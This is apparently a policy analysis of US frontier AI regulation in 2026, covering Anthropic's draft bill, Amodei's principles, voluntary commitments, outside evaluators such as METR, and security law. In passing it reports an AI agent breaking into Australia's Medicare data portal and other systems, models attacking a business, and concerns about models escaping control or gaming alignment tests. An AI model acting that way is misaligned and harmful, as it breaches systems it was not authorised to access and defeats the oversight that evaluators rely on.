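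The majority's reasoning could apply well beyond Anthropic, because any developer that updates a model or adjusts its safeguards can influence how the model behaves. Other suppliers might face the same label if they fell out with the government. However, a customer that objects to a supplier's terms can normally buy from someone else. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's talks breaking down, so the military soon had an alternative.

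The contract's full value was less than half a percent of Anthropic's yearly revenue at the May 2026 rate. The designation can cost the company much more, because defence contractors may have to stop using Claude in their military work and other customers may worry about being next. Anthropic has put no figure on the loss.

Other companies could see what had happened, and the export controls on Fable 5 followed within months. Axios concluded in July that AI companies "need to keep the government happy". Sam Altman called the review of GPT-5.6 "a very productive process" the day after OpenAI announced the model's wide release, with further reviews ahead. Such praise is weak evidence of what companies think of the arrangements.

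### The bill that Politico published

On 16 October 2026, *Politico* published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The bill would require outside evaluators to assess frontier developers and their models. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have 72 hours to tell the department.

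The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The government therefore could not block a model likely to cause a cyberattack with $600 million in damage and no serious injuries.

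Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, sets out the main objections:

- **Evaluators:** they would need no licence and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects them to compete by offering cheap audits that bother developers as little as possible.
- **Blocking:** the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no deference to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode notes that the draft did not tell it to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.
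- **State laws:** the bill would override California's S.B. 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's S.B. 315. It would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.
- **Updating:** the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define what makes a model safe. Only Congress could strengthen the rules.

The last objection is especially awkward for Anthropic. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, a character in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. If Anthropic thinks legislators are this slow, it should not want only legislators to be able to update a safety law.

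Hashim praised parts of the draft, saying its provisions on companies' security, models that escape containment and the automation of AI research were better than those in the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July. But the FRONTIER Act would set standards and licensing requirements for evaluators.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft bill in a statement reproduced at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He said that Anthropic took the damage thresholds from California law and that the bill would leave export controls and other national security powers in place. He also said that the power to halt a model was substantial and needed safeguards against abuse. He admitted that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and promised to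 revise it.

*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the advocates' claim that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop. This seems right for state courts, which would lose a power they might otherwise use. It is less clearly right for the federal government, which could still do what it did to Fable 5 in June, so Cimino had a point about the powers that would remain.

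Cimino compared blocking a model to an emergency order against an unsafe workplace. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who wants stronger rules, rightly replied that workplace safety law lets a court issue a temporary order before the employer has received notice. Mowshowitz wants the same sequence for AI, where officials stop the model first and the company contests the decision afterwards. A formal version of that power, open to quick challenge in court, would also protect developers better than the letter Anthropic received in June.

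The government had punished Anthropic twice in a year, which probably shaped the draft. Anthropic had good reason to want a judge to check the Commerce Department's power over it. The drawback is that this would also limit the department's power over every other developer, including a reckless one.

### Amodei's proposals of November 2026

Six weeks after the leak, Dario Amodei made a considerably stronger proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), published on 30 November. He thinks the industry now has to slow down, and he offers five principles for a law. He rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and believes that companies can build it safely.

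1. Developers would assess the risks of each frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would test every frontier model. The government could block a release, and also internal training or use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
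4. A "speed limit" would stop AI systems from improving themselves without human involvement.
5. The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

Amodei's condition for the blocking power is a "well-defined administrative process to avoid arbitrary, secretive judgement calls" (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). This condition keeps the protection Anthropic wanted in October, but an agency rather than a court would make the first decision.

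| Question | October draft bill | November essay |
|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates? | Registered evaluators without a licence | Government agencies or licensed organisations |
| What can the government block? | Release or use | Release, internal use and training |
| How serious must the risk be? | Imminent, and above $1 billion or 50 people killed or seriously injured | "Unacceptable" |
| Who decides? | A federal court | The government, through a defined process |
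| What happens to state laws? | The bill overrides those on frontier AI | States can go further in most areas |

The last row comes from *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026), which reports that Amodei wants federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" and does not want compliance to shield companies from liability. OpenAI asked for that kind of protection in March 2025. Parekh thinks the second and fifth principles together come close to a licence to train.

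The essay answers most of the October objections, but critics will reasonably wait for the legal text. Cimino had said that Anthropic did not yet know whether it could turn some ideas into law, including those about slowing the frontier, because they were too new. A bill would need to define words such as "unacceptable", and the October draft shows how much can change at that stage.

#### How the waiting period would work

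The fourth principle is the newest. A developer that finished a much stronger model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. The aim is to prevent a loop in which each model quickly speeds up work on its successor. The wait would also give people time to examine the new model first.

The wait would slow research much less than a pause of the same length, because researchers could keep working with the previous model. Suppose they work 25% faster with the new one. In 90 days with the old model they do as much as in 72 days with the new one (90/1.25), so the wait delays them by 18 days. A 60-day wait delays them by 12 days and a 14-day wait by about three. If the new model doubled their speed, the 90-day wait would delay them by 45 days. The rule would therefore slow developers most when AI was speeding up research most, which is when Amodei thinks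 the danger is greatest.

Under a 90-day rule, a developer that finished a much stronger model every three months would spend nearly all its time waiting, so in practice it would always build with models one generation old. The rule would also be hard to enforce from outside because a company's use of a model in its own research leaves no public trace. Only someone inside could check, so the fourth principle depends on the third.

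Anthropic has adopted a shorter version of the proposed 60-to-90-day wait. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research to make later models more capable, though safety and security staff can use it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen the wait.

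The company also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It used the time to strengthen security and alignment, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. According to an earlier post by Parekh, Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff from capability research to safety work and is moving over 100 more. Amodei considers six weeks a long time in a race where the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

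Amodei thinks China is rarely more than six to twelve months behind the United States. To address worries about China, he would pair domestic rules with strict export controls on chips, blocks on Chinese use of foreign data centres, better protection for model weights and action against distillation. If those measures preserved more of the American lead than the rules gave up, the country could accept the delay. Amodei has not shown that they would preserve that much, and several depend on the government rather than on developers.

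#### How others received the essay

The other developers are closer to Amodei's position than Terry (2026) suggests in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, which describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic. OpenAI published its proposal for shared safety standards on the same day, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a British proposal for a global pact to keep humans in control. But they agree with Amodei only on the general direction. As Parekh notes, OpenAI's essay names no enforcer and no waiting period, so it commits OpenAI to much less than Amodei's plan would.

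Nvidia is the main dissenter. Huang opposed Amodei's first call for a slowdown in September, while the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported it. At the time, Amodei suggested either limiting the computing power that developers use for capability research or blocking models that cross a capability threshold without matching safeguards. He now prefers the second option, which would not directly reduce demand for Nvidia's chips. Huang and Amodei also disagree about selling chips to China, where Amodei's plan for stricter export controls would still hurt Nvidia.

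Congress may be more receptive after January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. But President Trump could veto a bill, and Steven Cohen of Columbia University doubts that enough Republicans would vote to override him.

### What start-up founders and investors want

Start-up founders and their investors are much happier with the current arrangement. At San Francisco's Tech Week in October, KQED found them "ebullient" about the White House's reluctance to regulate. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) also considers the voluntary accord a positive step in many ways, though he thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

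Founders reasonably fear fixed costs. Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that staff, technology, internal policies and review committees "slow down development". He expected the rules OpenAI requested in August to raise costs for independent developers and new companies if lawmakers eventually applied them more widely.

Most start-ups, however, do not train frontier models. They build products on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or other developers, so Amodei's rules would affect them mainly by delaying better models or making them more expensive. A start-up that sells software for reading contracts would not need embedded evaluators. It might wait longer for a model that reads contracts well, but so would its competitors.

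The conflict is sharper for a start-up that adapts a powerful open-weight model. Safety advocates worry about such models because anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards. A law that covered only the original developer would not apply to someone who modified the model in a dangerous way, but extending it to everyone who modifies the model could subject thousands of small companies to duties designed for a few large ones.

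### Do the companies want rules to burden their rivals?

David Sacks calls Amodei's plan obvious "regulatory capture". The economist George Stigler made the idea famous in 1971, when he argued that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. An industry can do this by supporting costly rules that its smaller rivals cannot afford, or weak rules that keep stricter ones away. Sacks means the first. He wrote that the plan would create "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

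A company may support regulation because it fears an accident or because it wants to burden rivals, so support alone doesn't show which. Backing a rule that covers small rivals without a safety reason, costs the company less than its competitors, or requires something it has already built would be better evidence that it wants to burden rivals. Internal messages discussing the effect on competitors would be stronger still.

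As Parekh describes it, Amodei's plan would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which would leave out most of the small models that Sacks mentions. The $500 million revenue threshold in S.B. 53 has a similar effect. The burden would therefore fall most heavily on mid-sized developers. A $50 million compliance programme would cost a developer just above the threshold 10% of its revenue, but would cost Anthropic only about 0.1% at its May 2026 revenue rate. Sacks's argument about fixed costs is sound for mid-sized developers, even if it is wrong about start-ups.

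The waiting period is harder to explain as an attack on rivals. If it covered only models well beyond what others had, it would restrict the leader first and give followers time to catch up. If it covered every frontier developer equally, it might help preserve the existing order, which would suit Anthropic. The effect will depend on the wording. Anthropic's six-week training delay is also evidence against that explanation, because the company accepted the delay while its rivals were free to continue. Its 14-day wait is weaker evidence, because it is much shorter than the one Amodei wants for everyone.

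OpenAI's changed position on S.B. 53 fits the charge better. In 2025, when state rules would have required new work, it warned Newsom about the burden on smaller companies: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." By August 2026 it had spent heavily on monitoring its own training, and it asked California to require monitoring by other companies. This sequence also fits an innocent explanation, because OpenAI had just seen its models attack another business. Kimura thinks the request could both protect OpenAI's position and address a real danger.

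The October bill raises the possibility of the second kind of capture. Unlicensed evaluators paid by the companies they assess would not burden Anthropic's rivals much. The bill might instead give the whole industry a lenient federal system and remove the stricter state laws. Hashim thought Anthropic had put its business interests ahead of its safety concerns. Anthropic's retreat under criticism and the stronger November proposals make it less likely that the company had a settled plan to secure such a system, but they also show how much outside pressure mattered.

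In September, Sacks also suggested that the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher whose departure from Anthropic renewed calls for AI reform, was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). Even if that were true, it would show only that someone had planned the publicity, not who would bear the cost of the rules. Sacks is a venture capitalist, so he too belongs to a group with money at stake.

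Political spending is mostly evidence against a joint industry campaign for regulation. Leading the Future, a political fund that favours light national rules over state laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman, OpenAI's president. Meta set up separate funds to support state candidates who opposed strict AI laws. Anthropic, by contrast, announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards.

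These sums show that much of the industry was paying to prevent the rules that Sacks says it wants. Anthropic spent in favor of regulation, but the spending doesn't reveal its motive, since a sincere supporter and a company seeking an advantage would both do this. Lobbying disclosures help little, because American companies must report which bills they lobbied on but not which side they took. Brockman's record shows why statements and spending need to be considered separately. He helped finance a campaign against state AI laws in 2025 and co-wrote OpenAI's proposal for shared safety standards in November 2026.

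## Do voluntary commitments produce the security they promise?

Voluntary commitments have led some frontier developers to let outsiders examine them, but have produced little public evidence that model weights are safe from theft. In a study of promises made to the White House, 16 companies scored an average of 53% overall and 17% for protecting weights. These scores measure what companies disclosed, so actual security may be better or worse. Evaluators who have since seen private documents at Anthropic found weaknesses that the public could not have seen.

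### How companies did on their 2023 promises

In 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Apple joined in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks, protecting unreleased weights and reporting publicly on what the models could do.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. They searched each company's publications up to the end of 2024. A company earned a point only if its own documents, rather than press reports or leaks, showed that it had done what the indicator described.

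OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, took the top six places with at least 60% each. These are also some of the richest companies on the list and might have done much of the work without promising anything. We therefore cannot tell from the scores how far the commitments changed the companies' behaviour.

The weight-security score uses three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can reach the weights. The average score of 17% equals eight of the 48 possible points across 16 companies. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned all eight between them. The other 11 scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia, which both signed the September 2026 accord.

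A zero means that the researchers did not find enough public evidence, which can happen for several reasons. A company may keep its defences secret to avoid helping thieves. Some signatories hardly develop models, and Wang and colleagues think the government should not have asked them for the same promise. Meta publishes the weights of many of its models, and the commitment covers only weights that a company keeps private or has not yet released.

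A point is also weak evidence, because it shows only that a company described a practice, not that the practice works. A developer could publish a policy limiting access to its weights and still give hundreds of people access, while one that kept its weights on an isolated network but published nothing would score zero. Some disclosures, such as confirming that an insider-threat programme exists, would help a thief very little. Wang and colleagues argue that companies could disclose more information like this without harming their security or their business.

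The wording of the promises made them hard to check. The July 2023 text covered only models more powerful overall than any then released, so a company whose next model was slightly less powerful than the industry's best could say the promises did not apply to that model. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments define success, suit each company's business and let the public verify the results. They suggest, for example, that each company publish a report six months after signing.

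The September 2026 accord improves on the 2023 text in one respect, because its six signatories have accepted dates for hiring auditors and adopting standards. But "robust internal controls" is as vague as anything in the earlier text. The auditors report to a committee of each company's board, and none of the four commitments requires a company to publish the reports. Researchers who repeated the scoring in 2027 could probably establish which companies had hired an auditor, but might learn little about what the auditors found.

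### What outside evaluators found at Anthropic

An evaluator with access to private documents can learn much more than a researcher who reads company websites. In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that developers use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Participation was voluntary, and Meta joined even though it had no testing agreement with the US government.

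Anthropic also publishes regular reports on the risks of its own models. The second, from August 2026, raised the company's rating of the risk from misalignment (a model pursuing aims that its developer did not intend) from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed that a classifier meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons had a gap that went unnoticed for 11 months (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). A company can evidently fall short of a safety promise for most of a year without knowing it.

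Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic revealed problems it did not have to disclose, including that it had let AI agents with access to sensitive resources run without monitoring or restrictions. Such candour is a benefit of voluntary reporting, though it makes an open company look worse than one that publishes nothing.

On 20 October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that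 Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could identify weak arguments and missing evidence but could not inspect the company's systems for problems that Anthropic had overlooked, as it had overlooked the classifier gap. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions before publication.

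A judgment based on models' limited capabilities goes out of date as the models improve. At METR's estimated rate of progress, the length of tasks that leading models can complete roughly doubled between mid-July and early November. An annual audit of a frontier developer would therefore describe models far weaker than those in use by the next audit.

METR had much better access for its next assessment. In October Anthropic began giving a METR team "employee-like access", according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). METR then examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later Anthropic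 stated in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed, so METR's review may not have been the cause.

In May, METR (2026) also found that Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version. Outside reviewers can therefore correct a company's claims without legal power, provided the company is willing to listen.

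### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Evaluators also depend on employees talking to them frankly. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation found they had broken policies on handling sensitive information.

The three fired researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety (Associated Press, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

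Both accounts could be partly true. A developer has to control who shares its secrets with outsiders, and an employee can break a confidentiality rule while trying to warn an evaluator. But whatever OpenAI intended, other employees may now tell evaluators less for fear of losing their jobs. Written terms on what staff may tell evaluators, and through which channel, would protect both sides better than case-by-case judgments.

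### What the Medicare breach shows about voluntary reporting

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government did not learn of it from OpenAI until September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach in a speech at the United Nations and told Sam Altman he was disappointed by the delay (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*). Albanese said it had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

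The agent opened public and non-public files, according to iTnews' *Australian Medicare data portal "infiltrated" by OpenAI agent*. In SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), Albanese said nobody believed at that stage that it had reached personal information. He later called the direct effects minor. But the agent may also have compromised three other government systems, and the government could not start checking any of them for damage until somebody told it to look.

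Warnings are most useful early, before anyone knows how serious an incident is. If a developer waits until it has established the full harm, the records needed to trace that harm may already be gone. For example, if an agency keeps detailed records of network activity for 90 days, a warning two weeks after an intrusion leaves plenty of time to trace what the intruder did, but a warning after 100 days comes too late.

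A developer may delay a public announcement because early reports are often wrong, and because publicising a security hole before its owner has closed it invites other attackers. Neither reason justifies withholding the information from the owner, whom the developer can notify privately. Some of the delay may also have been on the Australian side. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and text messages revealed delays and worries in Canberra.

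Under a voluntary system, the developer decides which incidents are serious enough to report, whom to tell and how long to wait. A legal deadline removes some of this discretion. California's 15-day deadline, the longest of the three that CSIS compared, would have expired by mid-July if it had run from the day of the breach. But a breach with minor effects might not be reportable under a state law concerned mainly with catastrophic harm. Even if it were, a report to California would not by itself inform Australia.

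If a reporting deadline starts only when a company discovers an incident, the company has an incentive not to look for incidents. The monitoring duty that OpenAI asked California to adopt in August would help address this problem. The American arrangements are agreements between developers and the US government, so they don't ensure that other governments are warned. The White House's AI task force has since told developers to report security incidents, but a foreign government would still depend on American officials or the company to pass the warning on.

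### No penalty for breaking a promise

Critics of the American arrangements object that a company can break its word without consequences. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can make a company appear to have taken significant action when it has changed nothing. By early November the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance with the September accord, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

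Breaking a public promise can carry legal risk. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive their customers, even where no law deals with AI. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) cites the FTC's cases against DoNotPay and Air AI over unsubstantiated claims about their AI products. A developer that falsely advertised an independent audit of its controls would run a similar risk. A listed company such as Anthropic could also face claims from shareholders it had misled.

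This reply is strongest for specific promises. A regulator can establish whether a company hired an auditor by 31 December, but would struggle to prove that its controls were not "robust". The FTC cases also concerned what companies told customers about products, which differs from what a chief executive promised the president. And legal risk gives companies a reason to promise less, since a cautious lawyer will probably prefer a vague commitment to one that a court could enforce. The law firm WilmerHale advises companies to "think carefully before making voluntary commitments" and to check that these match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026).

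The other reply is that courts may come to treat a common voluntary practice as the normal level of care. BBB National Programs, which runs self-regulation schemes for business, cites NIST's voluntary risk management framework, which has become a common reference point for responsible use of AI.

A voluntary security accord could affect even a company that never signed it. If thieves stole a developer's model weights and used the model to attack a hospital, the hospital could sue the developer for negligence, and the court would have to decide what a reasonably careful developer would have done. If six leading companies had hired outside auditors under the accord and this developer had not, the hospital could point to the difference.

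But a lawsuit comes only after someone has suffered harm, and the hospital would have to prove both that the attackers used the stolen model and that better security would have stopped the theft. Common practice may also be a low standard. A court can find that a whole industry was careless, but this is harder when companies publish almost nothing about how they protect their weights.

Penalties and disclosure can partly replace each other. Suppose skipping an audit saves a company $20 million. If the chance of detection is 5%, the penalty has to exceed $400 million before the company expects to lose by skipping it. If published reports raise that chance to 50%, a penalty of just over $40 million is enough. Lost customers and bad publicity count as part of the penalty, so a commitment with public reporting can have some force even without a fine.

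Some companies keep expensive promises that nobody can enforce, as OpenAI did with its pauses in 2026, but they are also free to withdraw them. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an exchange in which Nathan Calvin of Encode pointed out that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to stop training when it could not guarantee adequate safeguards, and had adopted a second, weaker framework with no binding provisions on the internal use of its models. Dario Amodei defended both decisions as necessary for flexibility. He also argued that other choices Anthropic made, such as delaying Mythos and blocking many requests about biology, were commercially costly and raised standards across the industry.

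### Secret standards

As well as keeping its testing framework secret, the government has stopped publishing CAISSI's evaluations, and members of Congress began asking why in August.

ABC News contrasts this with car safety, where government researchers crash cars into walls, publish the data and set national standards. The comparison is limited because a detailed report on a model's hacking ability might help an attacker, while crash data does not help anyone injure passengers. Publishing a list of the models the centre has tested would not carry that risk.

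Anthropic addresses the problem of secrecy by showing the evidence to an evaluator and letting the evaluator publish its reasoning. In practice, the company still controls much of what the public sees. It redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a legitimate safety concern, but a company would also want to do this for purely commercial reasons, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive mattered.

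METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers still have to trust METR's judgment, but they know where. CAISI could publish a similar table without revealing any classified test.

Secrecy also slows the development of better methods. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that people cannot develop safety standards if they have to rely on opaque judgment. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control, and a good score on an alignment test may mean only that training taught the model to pass such tests. Other researchers can improve a weak test only if they can see how it works.

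### Auditors whom the companies choose and pay

Each company that signed the September accord will hire its own auditor. An auditor that depends on a client's fees has a reason to go easy on that client, and a company that dislikes criticism can look for a more lenient auditor.

Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, and investors still find those audits useful. But accountants work under detailed legal rules about independence, and a listed company cannot choose to go without an audit. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR would probably fail the independence test for accountants. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees.

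SE Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can end its access at any time. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. The comparison would fit only if a law gave evaluators a right to stay.

METR's published work is the best evidence against the charge that it is too close to Anthropic. METR called one section of the August report far from adequate and thought another might have failed to detect that a threshold had been crossed. An auditor under Anthropic's control would be unlikely to have published either finding. Anthropic has set a standard that its evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. It also works with SecureBio and Accenture, so it does not rely on one organisation's opinion.

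This record is weak evidence about the auditors that the other five companies will choose, since the accord does not define independence. Even a strict definition would not solve the whole problem. Cotra thinks the science does not yet support the current talk of "verifying" and "auditing", because companies do not yet make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute. An honest auditor can check whether a company followed its own procedures, but cannot yet say with much confidence whether following them makes a model safe.

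### Government testers who report to the White House

CAISSI belongs to the Commerce Department, but its officials have recently also been answering to the White House. Two former officials told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that the administration had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move there. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the science policy office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

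Critics worry that political officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Officials could also overstate a finding against a company they are in conflict with, as the White House has been with Anthropic.

Defenders of the change reply that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. It needs both, as it has no permanent director and a budget that the Associated Press puts at $10 million a year. That is less than the $15 million Axios reported in July and about an eighth of what the centre's British counterpart receives. A White House official also mentioned coordination problems to The Information, and a single line of command might reduce friction between the agencies that test models.

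The new arrangement may only extend existing influence, since White House officials had already forced out Collin Burns as director in the spring. The critics describe a risk of tampering, not a known case, but outsiders would struggle to detect it while the evaluations remain unpublished. WilmerHale expects the new Congress to ask how the changes in leadership and staff have affected the centre's capacity and independence, and congressional committees will be able to issue subpoenas for that information.

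## Which kinds of rule give more security for less delay?

A binding rule can require the independent checks that voluntary commitments lack. How much it delays a developer depends largely on when it applies. A duty to guard model weights slows daily work a little and a duty to report incidents hardly slows it, while a review before release holds back a finished product. The most promising rules cover few companies, set clear security goals and require outsiders to check the results. Where a review before release is necessary, published criteria and a deadline can shorten the wait. Most of the evidence for this comes from other industries.

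### RAND's comparison of four approaches

In their study for RAND, Mitch and colleagues compare four ways of getting developers to protect their models, and rate each one.

| Approach | How it would work | Security | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | Congress makes security standards compulsory for developers of high-risk models | High | High | High |
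| Authorisation for federal use | Agencies may use only models from developers that meet the standards | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | A consortium of developers writes standards and certifies its members | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with collaboration | Companies choose their own practices, with government intelligence and testing to help them | Low | Low | Low |

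The strictest approach would sort developers by how much computation they use for training. Those using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations would have to plan a defence against foreign states, accept regular audits, and let government teams test their systems by attacking them. A developer that failed an audit would first get a deadline to fix the problem, such as 30 days for a critical failure. Fines for the worst violations would start at $10 million and could rise by $5 million a day, up to a cap of perhaps 2% of yearly revenue. At Anthropic's May 2026 revenue rate, a 2% cap would be $940 million.

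The ratings are judgments, and Mitch and colleagues say that too little public data exists to establish which approach produces the best security. They also rate the burden of industry certification inconsistently, as low in one table and moderate in another.

The low ratings for self-regulation have the most evidence behind them. The Pentagon used to let its contractors certify their own cybersecurity. When auditors checked a sample in 2019, they found contractors without basic protections such as multifactor authentication. American health regulators also relied on self-assessment at first, and later audits found that many organisations lacked basic safeguards for patients' records. Both groups had legal or contractual duties, so a developer with only a voluntary commitment may well do worse.

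Outside certification can fail too. Researchers tested the scanning tools used to certify companies that handle payment cards and found that some missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses still received certificates.

### What happened on the electricity grid and in cloud computing

The American electricity industry tried voluntary standards for decades. After a 1965 blackout cut off more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States, power companies set up a body, now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), to write the standards. Some companies did not fully follow them, and NERC itself asked for legal powers. Congress granted those powers in 2005, two years after the grid's largest blackout.

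The power grid now has mandatory security standards that the industry drafts and a federal regulator approves. This arrangement draws on the industry's expertise but has not produced the strictest rules. A 2019 federal review found that the standards did not fully cover the cybersecurity practices that a leading standards body recommends.

Slow advance approval can weaken security as well as delay sales, as it did in cloud computing. Under the FedRAMP programme, a company that wants to sell cloud services to federal agencies must pass an outside security assessment and then keep scanning its systems for flaws. The requirements come in three levels, depending on how much damage a breach could do. The programme could not keep up with the number of applicants, and some agencies, tired of waiting, used services it had not approved.

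The case studies give no cost or typical approval time for either programme, so they cannot show how much security each programme added relative to its cost and delay. They do show that a regulator needs legal authority and enough staff. Health regulators lacked the staff and time for routine inspections. Their team of investigators shrank by 30% between 2010 and 2023, to as few as 60 people, while reports of breaches and complaints rose substantially.

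A regulator of frontier AI developers would oversee far fewer companies, which should make thorough inspection easier. But FedRAMP-style federal authorisation would require a new assessment after each major change to a model. Frontier developers make several such changes a year, while a cloud service may go years without a major change.

### The security duties now in law

The main laws on frontier AI require much less than RAND's strictest approach. The table compares the California and New York laws with the EU's code of practice. The code is voluntary, but the AI Act it is based on is binding.

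| | California, S.B. 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties apply from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025 |
| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers with a model above 10<sup>26</sup> operations and yearly revenue of at least $500 million | Frontier developers with yearly revenue of at least $500 million | Developers of models above 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and of smaller ones that the EU AI Office selects |
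| Protecting weights | Publish a description of how the company secures unreleased weights | Include security measures in a published safety framework | Adopt security measures as part of a safety framework |
| Reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent threat | 72 hours | Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach |
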